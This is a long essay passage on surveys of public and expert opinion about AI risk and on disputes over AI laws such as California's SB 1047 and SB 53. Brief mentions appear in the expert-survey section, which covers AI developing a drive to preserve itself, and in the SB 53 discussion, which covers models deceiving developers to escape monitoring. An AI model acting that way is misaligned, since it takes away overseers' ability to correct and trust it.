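Pollsters usually ask people what they think of AI, and seldom what they think of the camps that argue about it. So the best way to tell whether the public lumps the two camps together, as many essays do, is to see which opinions the same people hold. If most people saw hope for fast AI and fear of catastrophe as parts of one creed, those who accepted one would be more likely to accept the other.

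### Which opinions go together

The most useful survey here is Pulse, by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and posts its results on the Effective Altruism Forum. For the second wave, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and weighted their answers to match the adult population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

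About half of them, 2,818 people, also rated several positions on AI from −3 to +3. Everyone in this group rated one statement that AI poses significant danger and another in favour of accelerating AI. For the statement about ethics, half the group saw a version that only expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, while the other half saw one that put such problems ahead of more speculative harms.

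| Position | Average agreement (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|
| Concern about ethical problems such as bias and privacy | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems matter more than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Accelerate AI for its benefits instead of focusing on risks | −0.3 |

Americans gave acceleration an average rating of −0.3, which is only slightly negative. But Rethink Priorities estimates that over two-thirds of them would rate the statements expressing worry about AI higher.

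Averages can't show whether the same people hold these views, so Rethink Priorities calculated correlations, which measure whether people who agree more strongly with one statement also tend to agree more strongly with another. People who thought AI significantly dangerous also tended to be concerned about bias and privacy and to disagree with acceleration.

Émile Torres's map of ideologies puts accelerationism beside effective altruism. A map of ordinary Americans' opinions would look very different, with fear of serious danger from AI close to concern about bias, and support for acceleration far from both. Torres could fairly answer that a person can fear AI without holding any of those ideologies. But then, even where the shared-ideology claim is right, we learn little from it about most of the people who are afraid.

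Part of the pattern comes from the wording. The acceleration statement included a call to stop focusing on risks, so anyone worried about AI had a reason to reject it, even if they hoped for new medicines. The other correlation is harder to explain by wording. People who agreed that ethical problems matter more than speculative harms also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, although the first statement seems to imply that the danger matters less. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which would make all the correlations more positive. But they would have agreed with the acceleration statement too, and that correlation was negative.

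Rethink Priorities suspects that most people tend to worry about AI in general, while advocates specialise in one danger and sometimes disparage those who specialise in another. Responses to the two versions of the ethics statement support this. The version without the comparison drew more agreement and correlated more strongly with the statement about danger. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction did not make readers care less about immediate harms.

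So most Americans do not see present and future harms as competing concerns, and they do not combine fear of AI with enthusiasm for speeding it up. The statements described positions, not groups, so it is less clear what respondents think of the people involved. Someone could fear AI, reject acceleration and still suspect that Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky belong to the same clique. Many respondents had probably never heard of effective accelerationism, so they would have had no opinion about whom it resembles.

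These opinions were not very intense either. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society, 37 per cent answered "only a little bit" and 19 per cent "not at all". Worry had grown modestly since 2023. If you picked one American at random from the 2025 survey and one from either of two surveys in the spring of 2023, the person from 2025 would be more worried 57 to 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Compared with the summer of 2024, the figure was 51 per cent. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later in 2025. The second wave came well over a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it can't show how people reacted to the warnings of September 2026.

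### Users who want it slower

Many people who want AI slowed down also use it. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found in August that 72 per cent of Americans supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Among the most frequent AI users, 78 per cent did. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48 per cent of daily users are worried about AI.

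British opinion is similar. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, says that many people hold both "pro" and "anti" opinions at once, and that attitudes do not split clearly between the two. A typical member of the public may therefore have more in common with Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who wants AI to cure diseases but not to outthink people, than with Marc Andreessen or Yudkowsky.

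In Pulse, only people aged 18 to 24 and Asian Americans viewed acceleration favourably on average, and then only slightly. People over 65 were among the most opposed. Young people may since have changed their minds. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that the decline was especially marked among young adults. The two polls asked different questions, so this comparison is rough.

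### How experts divide

Experts have more definite views, and they divide over whether people can control AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said when they thought people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

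Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a "controllable tool". They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off one that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second saw it as an "uncontrollable agent". They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People in the first cluster wanted AGI sooner. The claim that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI scored 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

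These clusters count against the view that hope and fear about AI both come from awe at it. The experts who were most enthusiastic about AGI tended to think of it as software that would follow instructions. Andreessen's claim that the machines "work for us" fits that cluster quite well, but Guillaume Verdon's readiness to let machines replace humanity fits neither cluster.

The survey partly supports Emily Bender's complaint that people who fear AI believe too much in its powers. Safety researchers rated the statement that existing methods can produce AGI 3.57 on average, compared with 2.40 among other academics and 2.29 among people in industry. But that belief was weakest in industry, so the result doesn't show that the worried researchers think like the engineers who build AI products.

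Field thinks much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. One concept in the survey was "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew it well, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Fear of AI could also lead people to the research, since someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about how to supervise it.

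The survey is too small to support many firm conclusions. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, perhaps mainly those with strong feelings about the subject. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

Even so, the two clusters were less hostile to each other than people are in online debate, which Field says has "begun to turn tribal", with names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Some experts did set one danger against another, as advocates do. One, asked for the top misconception about catastrophe, wrote that the pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical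 ways". Most of the Americans in Pulse would probably have worried about both dangers.

### Believing the warning, distrusting the company

By autumn 2026 the chief executives of several AI companies were calling for slower development. The public largely agreed with them but had little trust in them. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down.

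The people who worry about human survival and the people who distrust the leaders must largely be the same. Only 26 per cent of the sample did not express distrust. Even if all of them were among the 73 per cent concerned about human survival, at least 47 per cent of Americans would be both worried and distrustful. The true figure is presumably higher.

Other polls from that autumn found much the same level of concern:

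- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a report by the Associated Press on its own poll with the research centre NORC, adds that only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it.
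- In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after that September's warnings. Concern had already been high in December 2025, when YouGov found that 75 per cent of Britons feared AI could pose a threat to humanity and only 18 per cent trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

Not all of the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll shared Yudkowsky's theory. The question didn't specify how AI might threaten survival, and when Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of those who were worried may have been thinking of terrorists or governments.

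Concern about extinction also seems to be a poor guide to what moves people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described both kinds of worry to the Associated Press. His main fear was that a line of self-driving trucks would take his job on Interstate 35, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

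The exact percentages deserve some caution because survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe. When Just Capital asked about a pause, for instance, it included an attractive reason for one, that researchers could evaluate each model more carefully. The agreement across polls is more persuasive, since several pollsters asked different questions and all found that the public was worried and wanted limits.

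### How distrust and belief fit together

Most people can distrust Altman and stay just as worried about the AI risks he warns of, because their worry probably doesn't depend on his word. They have heard similar warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and from films. Many also use AI and can see for themselves how fast it is improving.

Distrust can even be a reason for fear, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you consider greedy or reckless. To accept Coxon's own message, readers had to both believe in the danger and distrust the companies. One woman made a similar connection when she told YouGov's interviewers that AI companies should have no part in setting the rules, because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits".

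This combination is a problem for David Thorstad's suggestion that companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded. If their leaders hoped to win over the general public that way, they had had little success by September 2026. They might still have impressed investors or ministers, whom Quinnipiac didn't poll separately.

People who distrust AI companies tend to prefer that scientists judge whether AI is safe. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and the companies developing AI came fourth. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the result would be more convincing if a neutral pollster had asked the question. In Britain, DSIT, the government's science and technology department,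 found that 73 per cent of adults wanted scientists to take an active role in public policy debates.

Trust in governments is more mixed. Dreksler and colleagues found that it was often not high, and few Americans in the Associated Press poll thought either main party was better at handling AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 37 per cent trusted the United States. Americans who want independent standards may therefore want them to be independent of the federal government as well as of technology companies.

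### Do people think the warnings are self-serving?

A May poll by CBS News (2026) came close to testing the advertising claim. It asked Americans what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Of those polled, 78 per cent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 per cent said they were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 per cent must have thought the companies were seeking both power and these advances.

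CBS asked about the companies' motives for promoting AI, though, not for warning against it. Someone could think that Altman wants power and is also sincerely afraid. To test the advertising claim directly, a pollster would have to ask whether executives who warn of extinction mean it, are promoting their products, or both.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and asked them to explain their response in their own words. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

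| Reason for disagreeing with the extinction statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

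None of the listed reasons is that the people giving the warning stand to gain from it. The most common reason, that other problems should take priority, was closer to the distraction claim. People who gave it often named climate change, and one wanted resources for AI to go to "climate change and social movements". Younger people gave this reason much more often than older people (43.3 per cent against 27.8 per cent). A few people thought the real danger from AI lay elsewhere, such as in governments using it against their own citizens.

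If many Americans had thought in 2023 that extinction warnings were a sales pitch, surely enough of these 342 would have written so for Rethink Priorities to give that answer its own category. But nothing in the sentence showed that heads of AI companies had signed it, and people who didn't know that had less reason to suspect a commercial motive. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that the reasons people give are not always their real ones. Writers have since published three years of essays about the AI industry's motives, so the same question might get different answers now.

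### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name attached to it. Existing research on extinction warnings comes close to this design.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* measured the views of American and Dutch adults before and after they watched or read an item about AI risk. The items included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Salon and Vox. Musk and Hawking didn't make the same case in the same words, so a difference between their audiences could come from the speaker, the argument or the format.

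Field's survey of experts included a small experiment with the same weakness. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook; a well-known essay by Bill Joy on the risks of technology; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, perhaps because of his standing or because he argued better. None of the texts clearly changed anyone's opinion of AI risk, but only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text.

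*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of an audience taken before and after it heard one advocate of AI risk concern, Nate Soares. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, and the two wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together. In March 2026 Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on the book's argument, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put objections to him. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unhindered, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because most people didn't change their answer.

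People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So an advocate central to the movement that Gebru and Torres describe could still persuade newcomers. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93 per cent of them already agreed with the extinction statement. Some may also have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker expected it. No other speaker, such as an AI executive or a bishop, gave the same talk for comparison, so there is no way to tell how much of the change was due to Soares himself.

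In Pulse, women agreed more than men with the statements about risk. Since most of the famous people who warn about AI are men, this is weak evidence against one kind of messenger effect, in which people mainly believe warnings from others like themselves. But women may be warier of new technology whoever is talking about it.

### Where the distrust comes from

Distrust on the scale of Quinnipiac's 74 per cent is not new. In August 2023, 82 per cent of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to a collection of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen. People who think that lumping damages public trust might still see the Quinnipiac figure as evidence. Companies whose leaders warn of extinction while selling AI invite suspicion, and essays that describe the whole industry as a cult or a con might well add to it.

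Lumping could still have contributed to the distrust, because writers were already merging the two camps by that date. But the date makes it unlikely that the coverage of September 2026 created the distrust. People also have other reasons to dislike AI companies, such as the fear of losing their jobs. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

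The polls also measure trust in the wrong people to detect lumping. Someone who distrusts Altman because he sells AI isn't lumping him with anyone. Lumping does harm when that distrust spreads to someone such as Yoshua Bengio, who gives a similar warning but has no AI product to sell. Quinnipiac asked only about the leaders of AI companies. A CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34 named nine individuals, all leaders in the AI industry, and a majority did not trust them to "act responsibly", according to a TechCrunch article that a forum user reposted as *AI Crisis of Trust*. If pollsters asked about Bengio and Altman separately and people distrusted both equally, the result would at least be consistent with lumping.

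Even that poll couldn't show what causes the distrust, because people who read essays about Silicon Valley's ideology probably distrusted Silicon Valley already. A better test would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to read an article that treats Bengio and Andreessen as members of one movement, an article that explains their disagreement, or an article about gardening. Researchers could then show everyone the same warning, signed by Bengio for some and by the head of an AI company for others, and ask whether they believed it, whether they trusted the signatory and what they wanted the government to do. If lumping harms trust, people who read the first article should trust Bengio less than people who read about gardening. Researchers have already used part of this design on a different subject, attributing claims about AI's environmental effects to either a scientist or a journalist.

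## How has lumping shaped arguments over AI laws?

Legislators leave better records than the public does, because their bills, letters and votes show who accused whom of what and what happened next. In fights over AI laws, critics said that safety rules would serve Silicon Valley, either because the largest AI companies wanted them or because effective altruists with Silicon Valley money did. Hardly anyone argued that Yoshua Bengio and Marc Andreessen hold the same beliefs.

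### The advisers in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created the year before. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were then proposing to make companies get a government licence to work on advanced AI.

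Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network would draw Congress's attention away from biased and misleading systems already in use. She also thought that licensing would entrench "existing monopolies" because only a few companies could cope with it. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

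Strictly speaking, a foundation was doing so, but it had close ties to the industry. It had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. That spring it had also given more than $15 million to RAND, a think tank whose head had just become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Horizon's director said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, though it also promised "ideological diversity". Politico also reported that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had drafted a licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. A week later, Matsakis (2023) found in *The new think tanks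 influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of the city's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism.

This is good evidence that people who feared catastrophe were organised, well funded and not very open about it, but much weaker evidence that they were working for AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". A network serving both companies would have had trouble choosing a position on licensing.

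Others dropped the qualifications when they retold the story. Politico's introduction said the network was "potentially" benefiting top AI companies. Fortune (2023) said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The headline of Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) also described the result as "Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies". By September 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) listed conflicts of interest among political advisers as one of the standing complaints AI ethics researchers make about people who fear catastrophe.

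Congress never passed the licensing proposal. The accusations may have contributed, but Congress rarely passes major technology laws, and by mid-2024 it had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the elections.

### Who gains from a safety rule?

According to the economic argument about regulatory capture, AI rules can favour large companies even when everyone acts in good faith. Testing a model, writing safety documents and hiring auditors cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the burden is heavier for the small one. Large companies can also afford the experts whom officials consult. If voters are frightened enough, officials can even require a licence, and a newcomer then needs approval from a regulator that has spent years dealing with its rivals.

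The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of politics as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because they could sell it illegally. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. This lumping is more careful than most because it gives the two groups different motives and claims only that one is useful to the other.

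Raji and Andreessen therefore make much the same case against licensing, although she wants Congress to regulate AI's present harms and he wants it to leave developers alone. Their agreement despite such different aims is a good reason to take the argument seriously.

How much a rule helps large companies depends on what it requires. A licensing rule keeps newcomers out until officials approve them. A duty that applies only to very expensive models costs start-ups nothing, because they can't afford to build such models. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that such rules would burden "companies that already have vast resources" and so help smaller ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would keep today's leading companies ahead. He is probably right about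 limits on entry, but less clearly right about duties that apply only to those companies. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* accepts that licensing might favour established companies, but not that legal liability would.

Free models are a harder problem for people who want safety rules. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies publish for anyone to download and alter. If the law holds the original developer responsible for what strangers later do with a model, the developer may stop publishing. The start-ups would then have to rent models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't publish theirs. So even a law that exempts start-ups could leave them more dependent on a few large firms. But Meta, which was publishing its models at the time, would have lost from a rule that helped OpenAI.

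### A summit and two institutes

Politico also claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The British government held its AI Safety Summit three weeks later. Just before it began, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit was closed and preoccupied with remote existential risks from AI systems, and that the makers of those systems wanted to shape the rules. Sunak went ahead with the summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

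In February 2025 a Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias. If they had been answering the critics' letter, they would presumably have told the institute to study discrimination or working conditions. Days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. A wish to stay close to Washington explains the new name better than the letter does, though the government did not give that as its reason.

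The American counterpart faced a different accusation. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, were threatening to resign over plans to give Paul Christiano a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano was a former OpenAI researcher with ties to effective altruism, and the employees reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. As in the single-movement claim, he was suspect because of his ties to the movement, and VentureBeat mentioned no fear that he would favour AI companies.

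The story relies on at least two anonymous sources, and VentureBeat doesn't say whether they worked at NIST. The one outside expert it quotes by name, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be wary of evaluating hypothetical risks. But he also considered Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, as President Biden's executive order had told NIST to do.

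Within six weeks of the accusation, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety anyway. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed this institute too, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### California's SB 1047

The capture argument got its clearest test in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to shut them down, follow a written safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill's definition of that term does not mention extinction, but includes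 mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes committed by a poorly supervised AI; and other harms of comparable severity.

Opponents attacked California's SB 1047 both as the work of extremists and as a gift to big companies. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism (EA) by writing "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a web page from the trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes another opponent calling the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps".

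The policy researcher Dean Ball combined the two in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", and that many effective altruists wanted AI centralised "under a monopoly lab or the government itself". His one damaging fact was that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the center, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services if the bill passed. Hendrycks did not announce that he would divest until a news site had reported it. That is a real conflict of interest, but it would have enriched a compliance firm, not an AI laboratory. Ball also acknowledged that Big Tech had criticised the bill, which weakens the claim that it was designed to give a large company a monopoly.

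Google opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate such models, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America against China. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic at first thought it premature but decided, after Wiener amended it, that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reports. The whistleblowers, former OpenAI employees, pointed out that Altman had "repeatedly called for AI regulation" and was now resisting it.

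OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the claim that they were using fear of catastrophe to get the bill passed. It doesn't prove that the bill would have been good for competition, because a company may prefer no rule to one that hurts it, even if the rule would hurt its rivals more.

Some critics feared that officials would later extend the rules to small companies. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, told Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down". From 2027, the bill would have let a state agency change the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor, or the $10 million floor for companies that retrain someone else's model.

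Supporters distanced the bill from the licensing proposals of 2023. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that it "doesn't have a licensing regime", and Wiener contrasted it with the licensing that Altman had recommended. The charge of regulatory capture may have had more effect here than anywhere in Washington, by making even people who feared catastrophe reluctant to be associated with licensing. Or supporters may have thought that no legislature would pass licensing.

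Zoe Lofgren's milder criticism probably did the bill more damage than the talk of extremism and monopoly. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" rather than discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. She also worried about free models and start-ups. But she accused nobody of capture and told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions.

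In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers". He insisted that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation". He explained that California's legislature normally deals with one problem per bill, and he listed nine other bills on subjects such as deepfakes and automated decisions. Some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some of those bills. Wiener later told KQED that the harms SB 1047 covered were "not science fiction at all" and that people were already trying to do them.

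Wiener was right about the text, but Lofgren's impression is easy to understand. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill, and people who knew what the bill's supporters feared assumed that it addressed those fears. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) still introduced it as a law against AI's "most existential threats".

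Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, didn't repeat the charges of extremism or capture. He called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and didn't consider whether models were being used for something risky. He probably didn't think the bill favored big companies, since he complained that it exempted small ones.

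Newsom's reasoning was closer to Lofgren's objection. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". So the complaint that the bill was based on speculation may well have mattered.

Politicians don't always give their real reasons, however. Brice describes an intense lobbying campaign, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. Newsom began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. Any of these could have been enough to explain the veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated her view that the federal government should handle the issue, but Newsom had said that a California-only law might be justified. He did not mention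 China. Party rivalry explains very little, because a Democrat wrote the bill, Democrats in Congress attacked it and a Democrat vetoed it.

### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written while the legislature was considering the bill, calls it "narrower than its predecessor". The table compares the final law with the bill he had vetoed.

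| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Dangerous models | Developer must not release them | Developer must publish how it assesses and manages the risk |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
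| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Wiener dropped the ban on dangerous releases but kept the duty to tell people about the danger. SB 1047 had never been written around extinction, so this was not a move from extinction to transparency. In one respect SB 53 came closer to what Eliezer Yudkowsky fears, because its July 2025 version required companies to report any injury caused by losing control of a model, and any model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring.

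According to the committee's analysis, one reason for the change is that SB 53 followed the recommendations of a group of experts, whom Newsom had asked after the veto how to regulate the most advanced models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that their emphasis on transparency "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. Requiring companies to publish their tests and report their accidents was a sensible answer to a governor who wanted evidence, since it will produce some. But the bill was also a retreat from SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel" to that bill.

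The charge of regulatory capture did affect the wording of SB 53. The committee proposed to exempt companies with revenue below $100 million from the bill's definition of a large developer, in order "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law sets the threshold at $500 million. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers below that threshold who train very large models only have to publish a basic report. The accusation of extremism may also have had an effect. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 but is not among the sponsors the committee lists for SB 53, and nobody seems to have explained why.

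Chamber of Progress also opposed the new bill, and OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* warned that inconsistent state rules would benefit Chinese companies. Newsom signed the bill anyway and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states. The governor, the bill's author and several opponents were the same as in 2024, which suggests that the demands in SB 1047 had mattered more than the names people called its supporters. The name-calling may still have been one reason Wiener demanded less in the new bill.

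New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. She said she did this because the leading technology states should have a common standard. Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the act, so federal opposition didn't stop her, though it may have made a common standard more attractive.

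Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028. Illinois brought back one of the main requirements that California had dropped, so Wiener's critics had not made strict rules impossible.

### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", arguing that people should stop pretending AI posed no threat. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025)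 records a second charge, that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reduces Sacks's argument to the claim that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic and the administration agreed about so much.

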